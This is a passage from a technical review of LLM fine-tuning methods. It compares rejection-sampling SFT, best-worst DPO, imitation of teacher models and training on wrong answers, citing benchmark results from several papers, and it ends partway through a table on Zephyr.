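Large developers have relied on rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used only rejection sampling in earlier versions of the feedback training for its open chat models, and later followed it with reinforcement learning. The paper treats the gap between the best and the median sample's score as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best sample. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the literature documents the practical details poorly, including how to choose the prompts and the reward model. A carelessly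 tuned version makes a weak baseline, which may affect some of the comparisons below.

In principle, a model can learn to avoid bad answers by imitating only the best ones. In the four-answer example, the model gives the best answer, A, with probability 0.10 and the worst, D, with probability 0.30. If a perfect judge picks the best of five samples, it picks A 41% of the time and D only 0.2% of the time, because D wins only when all five samples are D. A model that imitated these picks perfectly would almost never write D. Repeating the process with samples from the new model would raise A to 93%. Adding the worst answer might still achieve the same result with fewer samples or less training.

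### Two early tests on chat models

Khaki and colleagues started from a Llama-2-7B model that they had fine-tuned on 9,000 conversations from Open Assistant. They took prompts from WebGPT and from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. One of their reward models was trained on a broad mix of preference datasets, and the other only on WebGPT. Their method, RS-DPO, trains on every pair of answers whose scores differ by more than a threshold.

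| Prompts and reward model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| HH-RLHF, broad | SFT on the best answer | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| HH-RLHF, broad | DPO on best over worst | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| HH-RLHF, broad | RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| WebGPT, narrow | SFT on the best answer | 5.15 | 68.2% |
| WebGPT, narrow | DPO on best over worst | 5.24 | 69.2% |
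| WebGPT, narrow | RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.24 | 72.3% |
| WebGPT, broad | SFT on the best answer | 5.23 | 71.0% |
| WebGPT, broad | RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.35 | 74.9% |

On the HH-RLHF prompts, best-worst DPO beat imitation by 12 points on AlpacaEval. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 to 2.9 points, so this lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On WebGPT the lead was one point, which could easily be due to chance.

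On HH-RLHF, SFT on the best of sixteen answers left the AlpacaEval score unchanged and lowered the MT-Bench score. This is odd, because DPO gained a lot from the same reward model's rankings. Khaki and colleagues suggest that rejection sampling did poorly because it ignores the other fifteen answers. They also suggest that their version, which they describe only as "1-step SFT", may have overfitted, which would have nothing to do with bad answers. Their DPO run, moreover, made four passes with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and so limits how much the model can change. Best-worst DPO beat this particular SFT run, but the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from the worst answer.

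The weaker judge probably doesn't explain why the lead was so small on WebGPT. Khaki and colleagues didn't run best-worst DPO there with the broad reward model, the better judge, but they did run the other two methods. Switching to the broad model raised imitation (SFT) by 2.8 points and training on pairs (RS-DPO) by 2.6, so the gap between them stayed at about four points.

RS-DPO's threshold tests show how noisy these scores are. The method keeps a pair of answers if σ(score difference / τ) exceeds the threshold, where τ is a scaling constant, normally 1. On HH-RLHF, thresholds of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 gave AlpacaEval win rates of 73.8%, 74.2% and 79.7%, so lower thresholds looked better. But on WebGPT with the broad reward model, the lowest threshold gave the worst result, 67.6%, below plain imitation.

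They also varied τ, and two of the runs required almost the same difference between scores: at least 1.388 with τ at 0.8 and a threshold of 0.85, and at least 1.386 with τ at 1 and a threshold of 0.80. These settings produced 63,796 and 63,938 pairs, so the training sets were almost identical. Yet the resulting models scored 77.3% and 79.7% on AlpacaEval and 5.31 and 5.36 on MT-Bench. Best-worst DPO led imitation on WebGPT by about as much.

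RS-DPO usually trains on more examples than its rivals, which could explain its lead. In a control, Khaki and colleagues cut its data to an average of one pair per prompt, and it still scored 5.37 on MT-Bench when trained on HH-RLHF and 5.35 when trained on WebGPT. But they ran this control at the strictest threshold, where the full sets were at most a quarter larger than the reduced ones, so it hardly tests whether the extra pairs matter at looser thresholds.

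In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers instead of using a separate reward model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, which gave them iteration 1. A separate chat model generated new prompts. Iteration 1 wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. They paired the highest-graded answer to each prompt with the lowest, dropped pairs with equal grades, and trained with DPO on the remaining 3,964 pairs to get iteration 2. Iteration 2 then wrote and graded the answers for another 6,942 pairs, and training on those produced iteration 3.

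| Iteration | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench | Agreement with people on which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 6.78 | 78.7% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 7.01 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 7.25 | 81.7% |

The model got better at answering and slightly better at judging. On 256 prompts, GPT-4 rated iteration 3 better than a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the human-written answers 62.5% of the time, and rated the SFT model better 9.8% of the time. The researchers' blind ratings on 50 prompts also favoured iteration 3. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the MT-Bench score rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The answers also more than doubled in length, which may account for part of the AlpacaEval gain.

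In the paper's appendix, Yuan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the worst answer from the effect of the best, which none of the evidence above does. They expanded the SFT data with 11,254 answers that the model had graded 5 out of 5, and tuned how much weight to give them. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%. They couldn't find any configuration in which adding good answers alone helped.

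The positive-only set was nearly three times the size of the first set of pairs, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the failure. But the two sets differed in more than the use of bad answers. The pairs included the best of four answers to each prompt, while the positive-only set included only answers that got full marks, which probably skewed it towards prompts the model already handled well.

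Full marks were also a poor guide to quality. Yuan and colleagues checked the model's grades against people's rankings of other Open Assistant answers. Each prompt had an average of 2.85 answers, so a random choice would match people's top choice about 35% of the time. Answers that iteration 1 graded 5 out of 5 were people's top choice only 41.5% of the time. The model was much better at telling which of two answers people preferred. DPO used that skill, while the SFT run relied on full marks, which could explain much of the null result.

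### Tasks with checkable answers

Judging answers is much less uncertain in mathematics, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this to make a cleaner comparison in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-2-70B-chat write 20 or 30 solutions to each problem and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They trained separate models using SFT on the correct solutions, DPO on the pairs, and a loss that adds the two together. They tested the models on GSM8K, the harder competition problems in MATH, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

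| Training, one round | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO on correct over incorrect | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO plus an SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Plain DPO beat imitation on the science questions but lost to it on both sets of maths problems. On MATH it was no better than no training at all, and running it after SFT wiped out what SFT had gained. The combined loss beat imitation on all three, by 7.9, 5.0 and 0.9 points. Doubling the SFT data on GSM8K didn't close the gap, raising accuracy only to 66.9%. These results are much better evidence that bad answers help than either chat experiment offers, but the correct answers on GSM8K weren't all the model's own, because the researchers included a human-written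 solution so that every problem had at least one.

Changes in the probabilities of the training answers may explain why neither SFT nor DPO was enough alone. SFT on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of both, while the combined loss raised the probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes DPO's problem to the rejected answer's dominant influence on the loss, and proposes a version that limits this influence. The problem is probably worse in mathematics than in chat, because fewer of the answers that could gain the lost probability are good.

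Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, also found the SFT term essential. They trained Qwen3-8B to choose the right software tool for requests in a simulated online shop, and to reason at length only when it helped. DPO reached 63.8% accuracy without the term and 89.2% with it. SFT alone was the most accurate method but produced the longest outputs. These results are weaker evidence about learning from a model's own samples, because they come from one synthetic task and a teacher model wrote the candidate answers.

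*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding the SFT term made a maths model worse. Partway through the third round, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers were −126 and −222 with the term, and −166 and −350 without it. Leaving the term out made the chosen answers less likely but nearly doubled the gap between chosen and rejected answers. According to the paper, the term helps when the starting model hasn't had enough SFT. Its strongest Gemma 7B model had three passes of SFT before preference training, which then added 6.4 points on GSM8K and 5.1 on MATH.

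Training on pairs also helps much smaller models. *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) added a DPO step to repeated SFT on a model's own solutions. This step improved two Flan-T5 models on GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic problems.

### How close imitation comes to reinforcement learning

Pang and colleagues tested imitation with only one round of samples. A fairer test would draw new samples as the model improves, as reinforcement learning does.

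Learning from the worst answers as well as the best is closely related to imitating the best alone. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, takes a supervised fine-tuning step on each sampled answer, scaled by the answer's reward. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that rejection sampling is a special case in which the reward is 1 or 0. Giving wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0 adds a step that lowers the probability of each one.

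*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on maths problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT, the repeated version of rejection sampling, then trained the model only on the correct answers. An improved version, RAFT++, also corrects for answers that came from a slightly older version of the model and limits the size of each update. GRPO and PPO are two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms. The scores are average accuracies on three maths tests.

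| Method | Uses wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | n/a | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Repeated DPO | Yes | 48.8% | Not run |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model without training on any wrong answers. Repeated DPO, the closest method here to best-worst training, did worse than RAFT, the simplest form of imitation. That comparison is less reliable than the others because Xiong and colleagues ran DPO with a separate codebase. Nearly all of DPO's deficit also came from one of the three tests, Minerva Math, where it scored 31.2% against RAFT's 40.8%. DPO was slightly ahead on Olympiad Bench.

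REINFORCE used the wrong answers and still performed worse than RAFT++ on both models. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues removed different groups of problems from its training data for the Llama model. Removing problems where all four answers were wrong helped a great deal, while removing those where all four were right made little difference. When every answer is wrong, training only makes those answers less likely, without indicating which answers should become more likely.

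GRPO avoids this automatically because it weights each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. If all the answers to a problem get the same reward, the problem has no effect. Pairing correct answers with wrong ones also avoids it, since a problem with no correct answer yields no pair. A reward model, however, gives five bad answers slightly different scores, so the best-worst method still trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

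One clear benefit of training on wrong answers was more varied output. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, but slowed as its entropy fell. Entropy measures how varied a model's output is, and a model that keeps writing the same solution has little new to learn from. GRPO kept more variety and eventually overtook RAFT++. When Xiong and colleagues loosened RAFT++'s limit on how much an answer's probability could rise in one update, its entropy stayed higher and it improved more later in training. So wrong answers help partly by preserving variety, and developers can preserve some of it in other ways.

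### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared updates from a model's correct answers alone, from its wrong answers alone, and from both. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems. They report Pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

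| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

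Training only on correct answers and training only on wrong answers gave similar results on a single attempt. Over 256 attempts, the model trained on correct answers solved fewer problems than it had before training, while the model trained on wrong answers solved no fewer. The ten-point gap on AIME at 256 attempts is only three problems, because that competition has 30.

A model can learn to be right from wrong answers alone because the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for right ones by the same amount. For the exact objectives that Zhu and colleagues write down, training on only wrong answers and training on only right answers have identical gradients.

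Suppose that A and B count as correct in the four-answer example and that C and D count as wrong. Averaged over everything the model might sample, either kind of training changes the logits of A, B, C and D by +0.05, +0.20, −0.10 and −0.15. Individual steps are very different:

| Step | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push up a sampled B | −0.10 | +0.60 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
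| Push down a sampled D | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.70 |

Raising B's probability lowers that of A, which is also correct. Lowering D's probability raises those of both correct answers, but also that of C, which is wrong. Real training takes many steps on small samples, so these side effects accumulate. A model trained only on correct answers concentrates on the ones it happened to sample, and Zhu and colleagues saw such a model's entropy drop sharply. Training on wrong answers also stops once the model no longer makes the mistake, which limits how far it distorts the model.

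The side effects also show the limits of learning from mistakes. Pushing D down does almost nothing for a good answer that the model rarely writes. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe the method as refining what a model already knows. Their experiment with Qwen3-4B fits this description. That model can already solve most MATH problems in its "thinking" mode, and they trained it with the mode switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets in thinking mode, while training on correct answers didn't improve it.

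Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that the result depended on the model. On the same Qwen maths model, training on only correct or only wrong answers improved training rewards, but using both worked better. Training on only wrong answers matched but did not beat using both on Pass@32. Training on either kind alone harmed a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on only correct answers taught the model to guess without working through the problem, and training on only wrong answers eventually made it produce garbled text.

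The garbling is expected when training penalises some answers and reinforces none, since probability keeps moving away from the model's likely tokens and some of it goes to nonsense. But the effect depends on which tokens the training penalises. Tang and colleagues found that penalising tokens the model was confident about made its output more varied, while penalising tokens that were already unlikely made it narrower. The second finding is consistent with the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe.

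Their results still favour giving wrong answers more weight than correct ones. On the Qwen maths model, validation results were best when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones. They also tested the one-tenth weighting from Zhu and colleagues, which gave a small but useful improvement over their standard two-sided method, averaging 0.8 to 1.2 points across five benchmarks, depending on the model.

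### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how well each experiment implements imitation. On GSM8K, one round of SFT on correct solutions gave 55% of the gain that Pang and colleagues got from their combined loss. RAFT++, which uses fresh samples in every iteration and a more careful update, gave at least 95% of GRPO's gain. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the experiments use different models and compare imitation with different methods, but they are consistent with the best-of-five arithmetic, in which one round takes A to 41% and a second takes it to 93%. Bad answers seem to help most when a developer draws samples only once, before training, as Khaki and colleagues did.

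Answers labelled "bad" also differ in how much is wrong with them. A program that checks only the final number rejects a solution with nine sound steps and a slip at the end. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) shows that wrong solutions can contain a lot of useful reasoning. It trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by SFT on 19,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 that all reached the wrong answer. The model scored about 32 points higher than the standard instruction-tuned version on the AIME 2024 competition, and only 5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on correct solutions. Training a model to make such solutions less likely penalises a lot of good reasoning, which is one explanation Xiong and colleagues offer for REINFORCE's poor results.

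Yet these nearly correct answers may also be the most informative. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during one critical phase of training, an additional wrong answer could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional right one, and that near misses had the most influence. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The two findings are compatible if the loss can compare a near miss with a correct solution, because the effects of their shared steps then largely cancel and training acts mostly on the error. Those effects don't cancel when the loss only penalizes the wrong solution.

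Finally, the experiments measure different things. In mathematics, the clearest advantage of learning from wrong answers is that the model keeps a variety of solutions, which helps over many attempts but hardly at all on the first. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench score a single answer to each prompt, so the experiments by Khaki and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues could not show whether the worst answer also preserves variety in chat models.

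## Does a model learn more from ranking its own answers than from copying better ones?

Most of the experiments on the worst answer kept the source of the good answers fixed. Developers usually have a broader choice. They can get reference responses from a stronger model or rank their own model's answers.

### A head-to-head comparison

Shi and colleagues compared best-worst DPO, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge, with SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers, using the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained extensively as an assistant, and on a Qwen2.5-7B model that had been through only an ordinary round of SFT. They later repeated the SFT run on Llama with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

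| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO on its own best over worst | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 28.7 | 40.7 | Not run | Not run |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher, imitation had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, by 4.7 points for Llama and 16.2 for Qwen. Arena-Hard showed no clear winner. Imitation was 1.8 points ahead for Llama and 2.1 behind for Qwen, and each of those scores has a margin of error of more than two points.

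Llama's 4.7-point lead on AlpacaEval is also less certain than Shi and colleagues' margin of error of about half a point implies. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that the standard error AlpacaEval reports for length-controlled win rates describes only the fit of the regression. They found standard errors of up to 1.9 points for raw win rates, and those do reflect the limited number of prompts. With errors of that size, Llama's lead is suggestive, while Qwen's 16.2-point lead is far too large to attribute to chance.

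Poor tuning of DPO doesn't seem to explain the result. Shi and colleagues tried a range of values for β and used the best one. They also list a model that other researchers trained with SimPO, starting from the same Llama model and using the same prompts and reward model. It scored 51.6 on AlpacaEval and 36.2 on Arena-Hard, close to the scores of their DPO run.

When GPT-4o-mini writes the references, best-worst DPO does better on AlpacaEval instead. Imitation raises Llama's score by only 3.7 points, and best-worst DPO scores 20.5 points higher than imitation. On Arena-Hard, the two methods are nearly level again, at 40.7 and 40.4.

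Strangely, changing the teacher lowers Llama's score by 25 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.5 on Arena-Hard. If Llama had mainly learned facts and skills from DeepSeek-V3's answers, the advantage should have been at least as clear on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts. Some of what Llama learned may therefore have been a writing style that AlpacaEval's judge scores highly. Shi and colleagues don't investigate this.

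Even when Llama imitated the better teacher, DeepSeek-V3, it gained only part of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. SFT closed 48% of the gap between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 on AlpacaEval and 22% on Arena-Hard.

### Does feedback make up for a weak teacher?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that researchers were overrating preference training because they compared it with imitating a weaker model than the one that ranked the answers. In the usual pipeline, a model first imitated answers from GPT-3.5, then trained on GPT-4's rankings of pairs of answers. Any improvement in the second step could have come from GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5.

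Their test used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. They trained several base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Yi, in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer in each pair.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

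Adding GPT-4's feedback after training on GPT-3.5's answers typically raised the AlpacaEval 1 win rate by more than ten points, although Llama 7B gained much less. But training only on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback step added little or nothing beyond imitation. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

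The set-up should have favoured feedback, because the model that labelled the training pairs also judged the final test, with the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues use a toy problem to suggest one reason imitation still did so well. It has 100 possible answers, ranked by true quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers, and another learns from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's own answers. The imitator ends up with the higher average quality because the student's samples contain almost nothing as good as the teacher's answers, and accurate labels can't fix that. The student could overtake the teacher if some of its samples were better than the teacher's usual answers.

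In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how often a student model's best answer beats its teacher's. They sampled five answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter student and had the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, score them alongside its own answer. The best of the five beat GPT-4 Turbo's answer on 15.9% of prompts at the start, 34.6% after one round of training and 43.6% after two. Some of that rise may come from the student learning GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, since GPT-4 Turbo also supplied the training labels. But the results suggest that a strong teacher's answers are most useful early in training, and that the student's own best answers become a reasonable substitute later.

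Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to feedback from AI models. People asked to write thousands of answers may write short or careless ones, yet still recognise a thorough answer. Their rankings can then teach a model things that their written answers don't contain. Fatigue doesn't affect a language model's answers, so its rankings add less to what its answers already teach.

Each of their pairs also contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, rather than the model's own best and worst answers. If the teacher is GPT-4 and the student is a small model, GPT-4's answer will usually win, so DPO will mostly favour the answers that SFT would have copied. Pan and colleagues showed that DPO comes close to SFT when a good fixed answer always beats a random sample from the model. The null result may therefore be weak evidence about pairs in which a judge has picked out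 the model's own best and worst answers.

However, when Sharma and colleagues paired two answers from the student, those pairs worked less well than the mixed pairs. Two random answers are often about equally good, though, and choosing the best and worst of five gives the judge a clearer difference.

### Using both

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues comes close to testing whether feedback still helps after a model has imitated a strong teacher. They took the models that had already imitated DeepSeek-V3, sampled five new answers per prompt, and ran DPO on the best and worst, repeating this with several judges.

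| Judge in the second stage | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE (words shared with the reference) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore (similarity in meaning to the reference) | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model itself, without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
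| The model itself, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Ranking helped every time. With ArmoRM as the judge, it added 15.7 to 20.0 points to the score after imitation. These gains are much larger than the small or absent ones that Sharma and colleagues saw after imitation of GPT-4.

Neither copying (SFT) nor ranking (DPO) seems to make the other redundant, since doing both raised AlpacaEval scores much more than doing either alone. Llama gained 24.2 points from DPO alone, 28.9 from SFT alone, and 48.9 from SFT followed by DPO with the same reward model, which is 92% of the sum of the separate gains. Qwen gained 52.4 points from the sequence, almost exactly the sum of its separate gains of 18.2 and 34.4. On Arena-Hard, Llama gained slightly more than the sum and Qwen gained 71% of it. Win rates can't rise above 100, so the gains may not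 add up exactly even when two methods are independent.

This makes sense if imitation introduces answers that the model would almost never have sampled, and ranking then makes the good ones more likely and the remaining mistakes less likely.

However, the models that went through both stages also had more training. Shi and colleagues didn't report a second round of best-worst DPO on a model that had skipped imitation, and Yuan and colleagues found that repeated rounds of preference training can keep raising AlpacaEval scores. Any further round of training on fresh samples might therefore have produced some of the second stage's gain.

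Imitation followed by DPO worked less well when the references came from GPT-4o-mini. After the second stage, Llama scored 42.6 on AlpacaEval when it judged without references and 44.4 when it judged with them. Both scores are below the 49.2 it reached with ArmoRM and DPO alone. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the gap, because ArmoRM and the reference-guided judge led to scores within a point of each other when Llama had first imitated DeepSeek-V3. For a model that is already a decent assistant, imitating mediocre references may be worse than not imitating any, at least as measured by AlpacaEval.

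### Using the reference to judge

The best judges in the second stage were ArmoRM, which needs preference data of its own, and the model itself with a reference to consult. Shi and colleagues call the second method RefEval. The judge sees the instruction, two candidate answers and the reference response, and must reply with only the name of the better candidate. Its prompt describes the reference as an effective and factually correct answer, and asks the judge to

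- check the facts in each candidate against it, especially numbers,
- consider how closely each candidate matches what makes the reference successful, and
- count material that goes beyond the reference as a fault.

In the rug example, suppose the reference answer includes a warning that hot water damages wool. Even a judge with no other knowledge of wool can use that warning to mark down answer E, which recommends boiling water.

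Shi and colleagues first tested this on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Eleven open models, acting as judges, agreed with people an average of 79.1% of the time when they used RefEval with references from GPT-4o, and 73.7% of the time with a similar prompt that had no reference. Earlier prompts that supplied a reference but gave little guidance on using it reached only 74.0% and 74.8%, so the instructions mattered as well as the reference.

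Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 60.1% with a basic prompt to 72.3% with a better prompt and 77.5% with references. Llama-3.1-70B started at 85.2% with the basic prompt and reached 85.9%. Reference quality also mattered. In a test on four of the datasets, references from Tulu-2-7B, a small and fairly old model, raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.4 for references from GPT-4o. But they raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.1 points, nearly as much as GPT-4o's did.

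Letting the model consult the reference during training raised Llama's scores by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard, and Qwen's by 4.9 and 2.3. The gains were especially large on coding and mathematics, where a reference often shows which answer is right. Qwen gained less on creative tasks, where two good answers may have little in common.

ROUGE and BERTScore also use the reference but measure only an answer's similarity to it. Both helped, and ROUGE added about ten points on Arena-Hard for both models, even though it only counts shared words and word pairs. But on AlpacaEval they did much worse than the model's own judgment without a reference. A bad answer can be closer to the reference in wording than a good one.

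The run without references in the second stage is also surprising because the model gained 13.6 points on AlpacaEval with nothing new from an outside model. It wrote the answers and ranked them itself, so it must have been able to identify better answers, by the standards of AlpacaEval's judge, more reliably than it wrote them.

### The case for contrast

Rosset and colleagues concluded that the difference between a good and a bad answer is a more valuable training signal than the good answer alone. This seems to contradict the head-to-head result.

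The researchers started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Their method, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), is based on a theory about games between two models, but in practice it is a carefully designed form of repeated DPO. In each round, the current model writes five answers to each prompt and GPT-4 Turbo writes a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo then scores each answer out of 6. The chosen answer must score at least 5, and the rejected answer must score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the current model wrote the chosen answer. They ran three rounds, each on a different third of the UltraFeedback prompts.

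| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5 after one pass of its original SFT | 10.8% | 7.0% | 6.88 |
| The same, then SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers | 11.6% | 8.0% | 6.92 |
| The same, then DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs | 19.5% | 18.2% | 7.38 |
| The same, then three rounds of DNO | 22.6% | 25.0% | 7.48 |

SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers barely changed the model, while both methods that used pairs improved it a great deal. But the imitation result looks suspiciously weak. GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline on AlpacaEval 2, so a perfect copy of it would score 50%. Four passes over its answers moved Orca-2.5 about 2% of the way to that score, whereas imitation took Shi and colleagues' models nearly halfway to DeepSeek-V3. Both groups used UltraFeedback prompts and the same SFT learning rate. Rosset and colleagues also report that two more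 passes over Orca-2.5's original training data raised its length-controlled score to 15.9%, more than GPT-4 Turbo's answers did.

One possible reason is that the Orca models had already learned from GPT-4's answers, so training on more of them added little. The experiment shows that pairs can help a model when further imitation has stopped working, but it is much weaker evidence that pairs beat imitation in general.

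DNO also uses answers from a teacher model, GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the chosen answer in 30,700 of the 60,800 pairs in the first round. The comparison with SFT therefore doesn't separate the effect of training on the teacher's answers from the effect of contrasting them with worse ones.

Tsai and colleagues later rebuilt DNO from its published description and did separate the two effects. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GPT-4o as teacher and judge, and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o itself. The win rate was 31.7% before training, 37.0% after training on pairs of the model's own answers, and 43.9% when GPT-4o's answers were added to the pool. On these figures, adding the teacher's answers helped more than ranking the student's own.

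Before adjusting for length, adding GPT-4o's answers made little difference. The raw win rate was 35.5% at the start, 40.9% with the model's own answers, and 41.8% with GPT-4o's answers included. The teacher's effect therefore appears almost entirely in the length adjustment. Adding GPT-4o's answers roughly doubled the average length of the model's answers, to 5,324 characters, and Tsai and colleagues didn't check whether the adjustment is reliable for answers that long. They also trained each version only once, and GPT-4o judged the final test, so it may have favoured a model trained on answers like its own.

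The DNO paper's comparison with SFT used training answers from different models, a flaw that Sharma and colleagues had warned about and the paper acknowledges. DNO reached a win rate of 45.3% in the main run, against 33.7% for SFT. But the SFT answers were the top-rated ones from UltraFeedback, written by models from 2023 or earlier, while DNO used answers from GPT-4o. Training for ten passes on the older answers lowered the win rate to 24.0%, below where the model had started. A fair comparison would have trained a model to imitate GPT-4o's answers, which the paper did not do.

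The choice of SFT data also matters on a test that doesn't need a judge. For *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten versions of each of 541 requests with checkable rules, such as a minimum word count. A model passes only if it follows the rules in all ten versions. SFT on Alpaca's general-purpose training data made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct slightly less reliable, while SFT on similar requests, with answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, made it steadily more reliable. The two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their answers, so a good teacher model may not be enough if the prompts are too different from what the model needs to learn.

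### Does imitation have to come first?

Developers usually do SFT first, then preference training. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, tested what happens without SFT. They started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to hold a conversation. Their SFT data was about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, which has answers from four models for each prompt. They used the highest-rated answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. None of these answers came from the model they were training.

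| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 1 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
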